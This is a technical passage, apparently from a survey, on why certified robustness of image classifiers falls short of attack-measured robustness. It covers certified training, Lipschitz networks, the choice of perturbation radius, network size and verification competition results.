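Giving the verifier more time or using a better one narrows the gap on a fixed network, but changing the training can narrow it much further. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues showed this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), using the mixed-integer verifier described earlier and a small MNIST architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. They trained five networks on PGD examples at a radius of 0.1, adding one change to the training each time. The table gives the results in percent. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly.

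| Training | Ordinary | Attack | Certified | Gap | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17 | 95.04 | 19.00 | 76.04 | 1,518 |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00 | 95.25 | 82.17 | 13.08 | 505 |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99 | 95.38 | 89.13 | 6.25 | 503 |
| + removal of some ReLUs | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 | 3.54 | 278 |
| + stability loss | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 | 0.80 | 101 |

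The gap fell from 76 points for the first network to 3.5 for the fourth, while accuracy under PGD attack rose by 0.08 points, so the two networks look almost equally robust when measured by PGD alone.

The certified accuracy in the first row is less precise than the others. Verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues ran it on only the first 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. With 100 images, a figure of 19% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small compared with a fall of more than 70 points. The longer limit also favoured the first network, yet the verifier still timed out on 77 of the 100 images.

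Most of the improvement came from ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the loss and so drives many weights to zero. This left the solver with fewer variables, and the number of unstable ReLUs fell by two-thirds. Xiao and colleagues then set every weight below 0.001 to zero and removed ReLUs that rarely switch. A unit that is on for fewer than 10% of the training images becomes a constant zero, and one that is off for fewer than 10% copies its input.

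The stability loss targets unstable units directly. For each ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, it adds a multiple of

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and this term is below −0.76. If they are −2 and 2, their product is −4 and the term is almost 1. Training therefore pushes each range to one side of zero. The average solving time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds per image, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.26 points. The verifier left 0.05% of images unresolved, so nearly all of the remaining 0.80-point gap comes from images that have adversarial examples PGD missed.

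Some adversarially trained networks are easier to verify than the first one. Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 4,804 ReLUs, 546 of them unstable, and a gap of 3.11 points at the same radius. A label such as "adversarially trained" is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap.

On CIFAR-10, the stability loss reduced accuracy more. At a radius of 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, and cut the gap from 24.2 to 6.5 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier found enough adversarial examples to show that the true robust accuracy of the network trained with the loss is at most 22.74%. The original network's could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, so the network that is easier to verify may well be less robust. At 2/255, the gap narrowed by 2.1 points, of which 1.7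 came from lower accuracy under attack and 0.4 from additional proofs.

### A gap without any verifier shortfall

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied networks where training can change the gap even though the verifier is already exact. In a binarized network, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit counts how many of its inputs have the right value and compares the count with a threshold. The whole network can therefore be written as a logical formula, which a solver built for such formulas can check exactly. On CIFAR-10, the solver reached an answer for every test image, taking about a hundredth of a second or less on average. Certified accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy, and the entire gap comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

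The next table gives their results in percent for CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at 2/255.

| Network | Training radius | Ordinary | Attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 46.58 | 33.70 | 26.13 | 7.57 |
| Small | 8/255 | 37.75 | 33.88 | 32.18 | 1.70 |
| Large | 2/255 | 47.35 | 38.22 | 30.49 | 7.73 |
| Large | 8/255 | 35.00 | 32.45 | 31.20 | 1.25 |

A larger training radius narrowed the gap on both architectures. On the large architecture, attack accuracy fell by almost 6 points while certified accuracy rose by 0.7, so PGD ranks the two networks in the wrong order. But a difference of 0.7 points between single training runs could easily reverse with another random seed. The result for the small architecture is more reliable, because certified accuracy rose by 6 points while attack accuracy barely changed.

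The gap narrowed mainly because PGD had fewer images to miss. After training at 2/255, 16.86% of the test images had an adversarial example even though the large network classified the original image correctly, and PGD missed 46% of them. After training at 8/255, the share was 3.80%, and PGD missed 33%. Much of this change came from lower ordinary accuracy, since an image that the network already misclassifies cannot become a missed adversarial example.

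Training against a weak attack can widen the gap. A binarized unit is a step function, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD needs a smooth substitute. With the usual substitute, a large network trained and tested at 8/255 had 22.79% accuracy under attack but a true robust accuracy of only 11.13%. Jia and Rinard adjusted the steepness of the substitute at the start of each epoch, choosing the value that made PGD succeed most often. Accuracy under attack rose to 24.69% and true robust accuracy to 20.08%, which cut the gap from 11.7 to 4.6 points. In the last ten epochs, they also trained on adversarial examples that the solver found when PGD failed, and the gap fell to 3.9 points.

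### Training on a verifier's bound

Certified training makes a verifier's bound part of the loss. For any image in the training set,

loss on the PGD example ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bounds

Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which can be low even if the worst loss is high. The basic form of certified training minimises the verifier's upper bound on the worst loss. If that bound is low enough, the verifier has proved the image robust.

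The most common choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), the crudest bound described earlier, which carries ranges from layer to layer. IBP training computes the usual loss from the differences between the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. CROWN-IBP tightens the bounds on the final scores with linear bounds like CROWN's but keeps intervals for the hidden layers.

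Training with tighter relaxations usually leads to lower certified accuracy, although they would seem a better choice. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give two explanations from earlier work: tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and interval training changes the weights until interval bounds are fairly accurate, which training on other bounds does not do.

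Such strict control of the weights limits what the network can learn, so recent methods combine intervals with attacks. SABR first uses PGD to find a damaging point in the box, then propagates intervals from a much smaller box around that point. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − τ) · PGD loss + τ · interval loss

Setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives IBP. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that tunes and tests many certified training methods under the same conditions, got the best results on CIFAR-10 with τ = 0.01 at 2/255 and τ = 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, a very small weight on the interval loss was enough to make the network verifiable.

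The mixed loss can be lower than the worst loss in the box, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust there. This does not make the final certificates unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Melis and colleagues keep the interval part of the loss but replace the attack part with a term that trains the new network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. Given an adversarial example, the new network learns to output the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and up to 5.40 points more than when the new network imitates the teacher's internal features.

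### The price of a small gap

The CTBench results show how these choices affect accuracy. Mao and colleagues used a seven-layer network with more than 10 million parameters and verified it with MN-BaB, the complete verifier introduced earlier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives ordinary, certified and attack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. EDAC is a refinement of PGD training.

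| Training | 2/255: ordinary | Certified | Attack | Gap | 8/255: ordinary | Certified | Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | about 72 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 | about 36 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | about 72 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 | about 42 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 | 0.20 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 0.17 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 | 0.18 |
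| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 | 0.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 | 0.61 |

At 2/255, ranking the four certified methods from smallest gap to largest puts them in order from worst to best. IBP has the smallest gap and the lowest certified, ordinary and attack accuracy. MTL-IBP's gap is 30 times as large, but its certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's, and its ordinary and attack accuracy are each more than 11 points higher.

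The entries of "about 0" rest on little evidence. MN-BaB proved none of the first ten images robust for these networks, and Mao and colleagues did not test more. Zero successes in ten trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. Even so, the gap at 2/255 is at least about 46 points, but at 8/255 it could be as small as 10 points for PGD training.

MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy is 10 points lower than EDAC's at 2/255 and 25 points lower at 8/255, and its attack accuracy is 5 to 6 points lower. SABR and MTL-IBP compare better with plain PGD training, whose attack accuracy they match at 8/255. On MNIST, an easier task, the losses nearly disappear. At a radius of 0.1, the best certified method reached 99.16% ordinary, 98.52% certified and 98.58% attack accuracy, while EDAC reached 99.58% ordinary and 98.95% attack accuracy.

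The networks with the highest attack accuracy are even further ahead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with built-in certificates, reports a record of 74% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, set by a network trained on 300 million generated images. The review does not give a radius, but 8/255 is usual for such records. If it applies here, the best attack accuracy is about twice the best certified accuracy in the table. The difference of almost 40 points is between two networks, so it is not the gap for either.

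Each row of the table also shows only one of a method's many possible settings. Lowering the weight on the interval loss at first improves both ordinary and certified accuracy, as Mao and colleagues found, but beyond some point ordinary accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy collapses. Changing the weight therefore changes the gap. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should compare whole curves of the best available trade-offs, not single points. They searched for such curves automatically and found settings of SABR and MTL-IBP that beat the published results at 2/255, including those from CTBench. SABR generally did better at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP did better at high certified accuracy. Much of the progress claimed in recent years shrank in this comparison, especially at larger radii.

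### Changing the verifier after training

Certified accuracy also depends on how well the verifier suits the training method. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and obtained the following certified accuracies, in percent.

| Training | Interval verifier | CROWN-IBP verifier | MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
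| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The MTL-IBP network has a gap of 67 points with the interval verifier and 3 points with MN-BaB, while the IBP network's gap differs by less than 2 points between verifiers. Changing the verifier also reverses the ranking of the networks. With intervals alone, IBP looks like the best method by far and MTL-IBP looks useless, so a researcher with only that verifier would have had no reason to develop MTL-IBP.

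Mao and colleagues trace this to how closely interval bounds fit each network. They approximate the network near an image by a simpler one and divide the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds. At small radii, networks with lower ratios had higher certified accuracy, and the best had ratios close to zero. The interval bounds on those networks are very loose, but few enough units are unstable for branch and bound to finish. In the MTL-IBP network, between 1.5% and 3.4% of units are unstable, compared with 32% in the first MNIST network from Xiao and colleagues. At large radii, the relation between the ratio and certified accuracy is much less clear.

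A mismatch can also occur between two methods of similar strength. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, who compared their own method of training and certification with Wong and Kolter's. Each certification method worked on networks trained with its own training method, but proved fewer than 10% of the images robust on networks trained with the other. Each training method had removed the slack in its own relaxation but not in the other one.

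Swapping one strong complete verifier for another makes less difference. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on 10,000 test images. Both proved 6,436 of them robust, neither proved 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. However, this network came from certified training. On adversarially trained networks, the verifiers compared earlier often differed by several points.

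### Networks with a built-in certificate

Another approach is to design the network so that a certificate comes with every prediction. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the constant for a network's scores is known, a large margin guarantees robustness. With both changes measured by Euclidean length, the guaranteed radius is

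certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 arises because the score of the correct class can fall while another rises. If each moves by 1, their difference changes by 2, but the score vector moves a distance of only √2. Computing the radius takes one run of the network, without solving a relaxation or splitting cases.

Almost any ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant, but a useful value is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, yet that margin vanished at a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

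To get a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the whole network, researchers give every layer a constant of at most 1. ReLU already meets this condition. A layer of weights meets it if its matrix never lengthens a vector, and orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, are a common choice. Some methods add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but the constraint then holds only approximately. Others keep the matrices orthogonal by computing them from unrestricted parameters or by moving the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at each training step. The loss must also reward large margins, because small margins give certified radii that are correct but too small to be useful.

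These networks are now far larger than those in the earlier experiments. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of using convolutions, each layer multiplies the features by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions and applies the inverse of the matrix. Every step preserves length, because orthogonal matrices do and a shift only rearranges values. At a Euclidean radius of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. This does not show whether the gap narrowed, because accuracy under attack may have risen too.

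A Euclidean radius of 1 cannot be compared directly with a per-value radius such as 2/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each changes by δ, the Euclidean length of the change is δ√150,528, or about 388δ. A Euclidean radius of 1 therefore covers the whole box of changes of up to δ per value only if δ is at most about 1/388, or 0.66/255. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, covering the box takes a Euclidean radius of 0.43 for 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255. The Euclidean certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, which the box excludes.

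Not every architecture can be scaled as LipNeXt was. Attention, the central operation in the transformers used for language models, multiplies parts of its input together, so its output can change at an unlimited rate. Some replacements for attention limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certificates are only as reliable as the computed constant. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can lengthen a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in a widely used implementation led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples lay within that radius. Attacks can expose such errors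 because attack-measured robustness cannot fall below certified robustness when the certificates are correct.

A Lipschitz certificate is calculated as if the margin shrinks at the fastest rate allowed anywhere, regardless of how the network behaves near a particular image. It is therefore an incomplete verifier, meaning that it can fail to certify images that are robust. A verifier that searched around each image could prove more of them robust and narrow the gap without any change to the network. Because the gap depends on both the network and the verifier, a smaller gap is evidence of a better verifier only if the network has stayed the same.

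## How the gap changes with perturbation radius

The gap also depends on the perturbation radius, even when the network, attack and verifier stay the same. At a radius of zero, the box around an image contains only that image, so the attack and the verifier both run the network on it and the gap is zero. At a large enough radius, the attack succeeds on every image, and the gap is zero again. A paper that reports the gap at one radius gives only one point on the curve between these two extremes.

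### Two radii for each image

Each test image has a proved radius l, the largest radius at which the verifier proves it robust, and an attack radius u, the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack finds. Both are zero if the network misclassifies the unchanged image. A proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. For the same reason, an adversarial example remains available to the attack at every larger radius. At radius ε, therefore,

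certified accuracy = share of images with l ≥ ε

attack accuracy = share of images with u > ε

gap = share of images with l < ε < u

Separate runs at different radii can deviate slightly from this pattern. For example, a PGD run at 8/255 may miss an adversarial example that a run at 4/255 found.

Suppose that the proved radii l are spread evenly from 0 to some value a, and that the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds, u, is exactly 2l for every image. Up to ε = a, certified accuracy is 1 − ε/a and attack accuracy is 1 − ε/(2a), so the gap is ε/(2a) and rises linearly to 50 percentage points. Beyond a, certified accuracy is zero, so the gap equals attack accuracy, which falls to zero at 2a.

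If a is 8/255, the gap is 3 points at a radius of 0.5/255, 12.5 points at 2/255 and 50 points at 8/255. The same verifier and attack can produce any gap from 0 to 50 points, depending on the radius a paper reports. The gap is 25 points at both 4/255 and 12/255, but certified accuracy is 50% at the smaller radius and zero at the larger one. A gap that shrinks as the radius grows may only mean that certified accuracy has already reached zero while attack-measured accuracy is still falling.

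If u is r times l, the same calculation gives a peak of 1 − 1/r. The ratios of 1.5 to 5 that Salman and colleagues measured on MNIST networks would give peaks of 33 to 80 percentage points. Researchers who choose smaller radii for larger networks can therefore report similar gaps for networks that differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

### Why a larger radius makes proofs harder

A ReLU in the first layer receives z = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If its input on the unchanged image is z₀, its range over the box is

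z₀ − ε·Σ|wᵢ| ≤ z ≤ z₀ + ε·Σ|wᵢ|

The unit is therefore unstable when |z₀| is less than ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 10 and z₀ is 0.2. At a radius of 2/255, the unit's input can move by up to 0.08, so the unit stays on. At 8/255, it can move by up to 0.31, and the unit becomes unstable.

In deeper layers, any unit that can switch within a small box can also switch within a larger one, so the number of unstable units never falls as the radius grows. Looser ranges may also lead the verifier to treat some units that never switch as unstable.

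The error from each unstable unit also grows, because the triangle relaxation becomes looser as the unit's range widens. The smallest true margin in the box shrinks too, so a smaller error can make the verifier's lower bound negative. Branch and bound can remove the error, but it may have to examine many more cases.

Larger perturbations are also harder to verify when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. The verifier introduced in *FocusBranch* (2026) verified 99.8% of candidate problems when 3 pixels could change, 98.8% with 4 and 86.6% with 5. The 3-pixel tests included two difficult networks that the other tests left out, so the decline is not due to those networks. The number of possible pixel sets grows very quickly, from about 80 million sets of 3 pixels to 2.4 trillion sets of 5 in a 28-by-28 image.

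### A benchmark at three radii

In *SoK*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared verifiers on seven CIFAR-10 architectures, using 100 test images, a limit of 60 seconds per image and PGD with 100 steps. The paper gives results at a radius of 8/255, and its companion web page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, adds 0.5/255 and 2/255. The table shows two convolutional architectures, with certified accuracy from CROWN. None of the other 16 verifiers proved more images robust on any of these networks. All figures are percentages of the 100 images.

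| Convolutional layers | Radius | Training | Ordinary | Attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5/255 | ordinary | 57 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Two | 2/255 | adversarial | 54 | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Two | 8/255 | adversarial | 44 | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| Four | 0.5/255 | ordinary | 68 | 61 | 52 | 9 |
| Four | 2/255 | adversarial | 66 | 52 | 19 | 33 |
| Four | 8/255 | adversarial | 53 | 33 | 1 | 32 |

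The gap grows at each step for the architecture with two convolutional layers. For the one with four, it levels off between 2/255 and 8/255 because certified accuracy has almost reached zero. CROWN proved 19 images robust at the smaller radius and only 1 at the larger, while attack accuracy fell by about the same amount, so the levelling off does not mean that CROWN improved.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the radius, because Li and colleagues trained separate networks for each radius. They used adversarial training at the matching radius for the networks tested at 2/255 and 8/255, and ordinary training for those tested at 0.5/255. The training method can matter more than the radius. With CROWN-IBP training, the best verifier left a gap of 1 point at 2/255 and 3 points at 8/255 on the architecture with four convolutional layers. The 17 verifiers did not include β-CROWN or its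 successors, which would probably narrow the gaps on the adversarially trained networks.

### The area under the gap curve

One way to avoid choosing a radius is to measure the area under the whole gap curve. An image contributes to the gap only at radii between its l and its u, so it adds u − l to the total. Averaging over the n test images gives

∫ gap(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ) = average u − average l

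In the example with evenly spread radii, the curve is a triangle with base 2a and height 1/2, so its area is a/2. The average attack radius is a and the average proved radius is a/2, so the difference between them is also a/2.

Like the gap at a single radius, the area combines the failures of the attack and the verifier. If c is the true distance at which an image stops being robust, the attack's error is u − c and the verifier's is c − l. Still, u − l is more informative about a verifier than l alone, because a larger l could come from a more robust network or a more precise verifier. *DualApp* (2022) describes l, the largest proved radius, as a measure of both robustness and precision.

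The companion page to *SoK* lists both averages, which appear to cover only correctly classified images. The averages for the two networks adversarially trained at 2/255 are given below in units of 1/255.

| Convolutional layers | Average l, CROWN | Average u, PGD | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.60 | 7.19 | 4.6 |
| Four | 1.55 | 6.63 | 5.1 |

The areas differ by only 11%, but the gaps at 2/255 were 9 and 33 points, or 17% and 50% of correctly classified images. CROWN stops certifying images at smaller radii for the network with four convolutional layers, so a comparison at 2/255 makes the difference look especially large. The gap at 2/255 is therefore a poor summary of how the verifier performs at other radii.

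The area has the opposite problem, because it gives large radii as much weight as small ones and grows when a network becomes more robust. For the architecture with two convolutional layers, adversarial training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 more than doubles the area, from 4.6 to 10.1, although the average radius CROWN proves also doubles. Dividing the area by the average attack radius largely removes this effect, giving 64% after training at 2/255 and 66% at 8/255. For the architecture with four convolutional layers, the figures are 77% and 78%, which show more clearly that CROWN does worse on that architecture.

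The main drawback of the area is the computation it requires, because finding l takes a search over radii with a separate verifier run at each step. Halving an interval of 0.5 until it is no wider than 0.001 takes nine runs per image, while certified accuracy at a fixed radius takes one.

### Robustness distributions

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran such a search with complete verifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They call the largest radius at which an image is robust its critical ε. A perfect attack and a perfect verifier would both find this value, so l and u would meet there. The critical ε values for a set of images form a robustness distribution, and the share of images whose critical ε is above a given radius is the network's true robust accuracy at that radius.

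The experiments began with 12 fully connected MNIST networks that had ordinary training. Each network was tested on the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. A branch-and-bound verifier searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour per query. If the verifier proved an image robust at 0.003 and found an adversarial example at 0.005, then 0.003 was recorded as a lower bound on the critical ε.

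The search runs two queries at once, at different radii. An adversarial example at the smaller radius makes the query at the larger one unnecessary, and a proof of robustness at the larger radius also covers the smaller one. On the training images, the search took an average of 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image. Timeouts or other failures left a range of radii unresolved in only 61 of 2,301 searches.

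The resulting distributions show that networks can rank differently at different radii. At 0.012, a radius that many papers use, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for the first network and 66% for the second. Loose verification cannot explain the reversal, because the searches had settled nearly every image.

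In a statistical test, the critical values for 11 of the 12 networks did not deviate significantly from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, many images have small critical values and a few have much larger ones. If the pattern held generally, researchers could estimate robust accuracy at many radii from a modest sample. The evidence is limited, however, because a test on about 100 images can miss moderate deviations. Samples of 400 images failed the test, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to its strictness with large samples and discrete values. They also found that adversarial training often changed the shape of the distribution.

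Verification queries were hardest at radii close to an image's critical ε, the radius above which adversarial examples exist. Robustness is easy to prove far below it, where the margin is large, and adversarial examples are easy to find far above it. The gap at a given radius therefore comes largely from images whose critical ε is close to that radius, and it can be small just because there are few such images.

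Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on two convolutional MNIST architectures, again with an hour per query. They report the average of u − l for each network, which is the area under its gap curve for correctly classified images. The smallest possible value is 0.002, the spacing between the radii they tested. DiffAI trains on bounds from a verifier. The radii in the table are those used in adversarial training.

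| Architecture | Training | Average l | Average u − l | GPU hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.138 | 0.012 | 2.7 |
| ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| ConvSmall | adversarial | 0.159 | 0.037 | 10.1 |
| ConvMed | ordinary | 0.127 | 0.016 | 3.6 |
| ConvMed | adversarial, 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 10.9 |
| ConvMed | adversarial, 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.036 | 8.1 |

On ConvSmall, adversarial training gave an area six times as large as DiffAI did, and the search took 12 times as long. On ConvMed, training at the larger radius more than doubled the average proved radius and reduced the area by about a third. At 10 hours per image, measuring the area on 1,000 images would take more than a year on one graphics processor.

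On CIFAR-10, the searches often failed. For a fully connected network with adversarial training, timeouts or memory errors left 62% of the test images without a successful query at any radius. The reported average of 0.023 for u − l excludes those images, so it probably understates the area. The area is therefore hardest to measure on the networks that verifiers handle worst, where a gap at one radius is often the only figure available.

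## How model size and architecture change the gap

Among the seven benchmark networks, one of the two larger ones had the largest gap, but training affected the gap at least as much as size did. A clean test of size would change only the number of layers or their width, and four fully connected MNIST networks come close to that. They have five or eight hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and Wang and colleagues verified all four on the same 1,000 test images. The table gives attack accuracy in percent and the gap that each of three verifiers left, in percentage points.

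| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Attack accuracy | Gap, CROWN | Gap, PRIMA | Gap, β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 500 | 84.2 | 68.2 | 33.2 | 14.3 |
| 8 of 100 | 800 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 20.0 |
| 5 of 200 | 1,000 | 90.1 | 60.9 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| 8 of 200 | 1,600 | 91.1 | 65.2 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

### Depth and width

With β-CROWN, adding three layers widens the gap by 5.7 points at width 100 and by 4.9 at width 200. The choice of images is unlikely to explain these increases, since the standard error of each is about 1.7 points even if the two gaps are treated as independent. PRIMA's gaps also grow with depth. Deeper networks have more ReLUs that the verifier may need to split, and slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

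The evidence is limited because it includes only one trained network of each shape. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had identical architectures, yet their certified accuracy varied from seed to seed by far more than the difference between shapes here.

The gap is smaller for the wider networks, by 1.6 points at five layers and 2.4 at eight, but this comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of the radius. In the standard version of this benchmark, the radius is 0.026 for networks of width 100 and 0.015 for those of width 200, and Wang and colleagues kept the settings of earlier papers. The wider networks therefore face changes only 58% as large. The smaller radius is a simpler explanation for the smaller gap, since it would be odd if wider networks were easier to verify.

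The ranking of the four networks by gap also depends on the verifier. The smallest network has the largest gap with CROWN but the second smallest with β-CROWN. At width 100, CROWN even reverses the pattern of deeper networks having larger gaps. Its gap is 4.4 points smaller on the deeper network, half because fewer images survive the attack and half because CROWN certifies more images.

### Convolutional layers

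The number of ReLUs predicts the gap poorly across architectures. On the small convolutional MNIST network described earlier, β-CROWN left a gap of only 0.5 points, even though the radius was several times larger than those used for the fully connected networks. All five networks had ordinary training. β-CROWN took an average of 7 seconds per image on the convolutional network, compared with 86 to 103 seconds on the fully connected ones.

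Part of the reason may be that each convolutional unit has few inputs. A first-layer unit in a fully connected MNIST network takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, while one with a 4-by-4 filter takes a weighted sum of 16. That sum can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so if the weights had the same average size, the fully connected unit's range would be 49 times as wide. Trained filters usually have larger weights, which offsets some of the difference.

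*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same sparsity reduces the computation needed for bounds. To bound a unit, a verifier like CROWN works backwards through the layers and tracks every earlier unit that can influence it. If a 3-by-3 filter follows a 2-by-2 filter, the verifier tracks 3 by 3 positions one layer back and 4 by 4 positions two layers back. In fully connected layers, it tracks every unit. For a network with n fully connected layers of N units each, bounding all the units takes on the order of n²N³ operations, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by four and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

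### A residual network with no gap

Wang and colleagues found no gap on one CIFAR-10 residual network, a type of network in which some connections skip layers and add their input to a later output. Of 1,000 test images, the network still classified 248 correctly under attack, and β-CROWN proved all 248 robust, in an average of 1.6 seconds. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore exactly 24.8%. The gap might not be zero on a larger test set, but it is probably below 0.3 percentage points, since none of the 1,000 images was left unresolved.

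Most of this is due to how the network was trained. In the standard benchmark, the network was trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, and the radius is 8/255. Consistent with this, CROWN alone, without case splitting, verified 241 of the 248 images. That left only seven for β-CROWN to add, so the result is weak evidence of how well β-CROWN handles residual networks in general.

A network can have a gap of zero and still classify poorly. For example, a network of any size that always answers "cat" is trivial to verify, and on CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack would both be 10%. The residual network does much better than that, but it still misclassifies three-quarters of the test images, either as they are or after a perturbation within the radius.

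### Competition results on larger networks

Most results on larger networks come from problem sets made for the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Two of these sets use residual networks, one with images from CIFAR-100 and the other with images from TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, while TinyImageNet has 200 classes and four times as many pixels per image. The networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier. In the BICCOS paper, Zhou and colleagues report that such networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, 7 to 16 times as many as CNN-B.

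Each set has 200 instances, and an instance is one image with a radius and a time limit. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al.) reports how many of them each verifier proved.

| Verifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 131 | 144 |
| Upper bound | 168 | 157 |

The number of unresolved instances falls from 49 to 37 on CIFAR-100 and from 22 to 13 on TinyImageNet between the first and fourth rows. Clipping's measured contribution depends partly on the baseline. It added 6 and 4 proved instances, instead of 10 and 6, when compared with the 125 and 140 that BICCOS proved in its original paper.

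β-CROWN proved the same number in both papers, although its average time per proof fell from 15.5 to 8.2 seconds on CIFAR-100 and from 28.9 to 8.7 on TinyImageNet. Running two to three times as fast gained it nothing within the limit of 100 seconds.

Network size affects which methods help. GCP-CROWN, which uses cuts from a mixed-integer solver, had done well on small networks. On the larger ones, Zhou and colleagues found that it proved 119 and 134 instances, no more than β-CROWN proved without cuts. BICCOS, which does not need that solver, still proved a few more.

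### How the instances were chosen

Dividing 131 by 200 gives 65.5%, but this is not a certified accuracy, because the 200 images are not a random sample of the test set. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, drew images at random but removed those that plain CROWN could prove robust, to make the set harder. They kept some images with adversarial examples, around 18% of the set, to catch any verifier that wrongly declares everything robust. The selection for TinyImageNet was similar.

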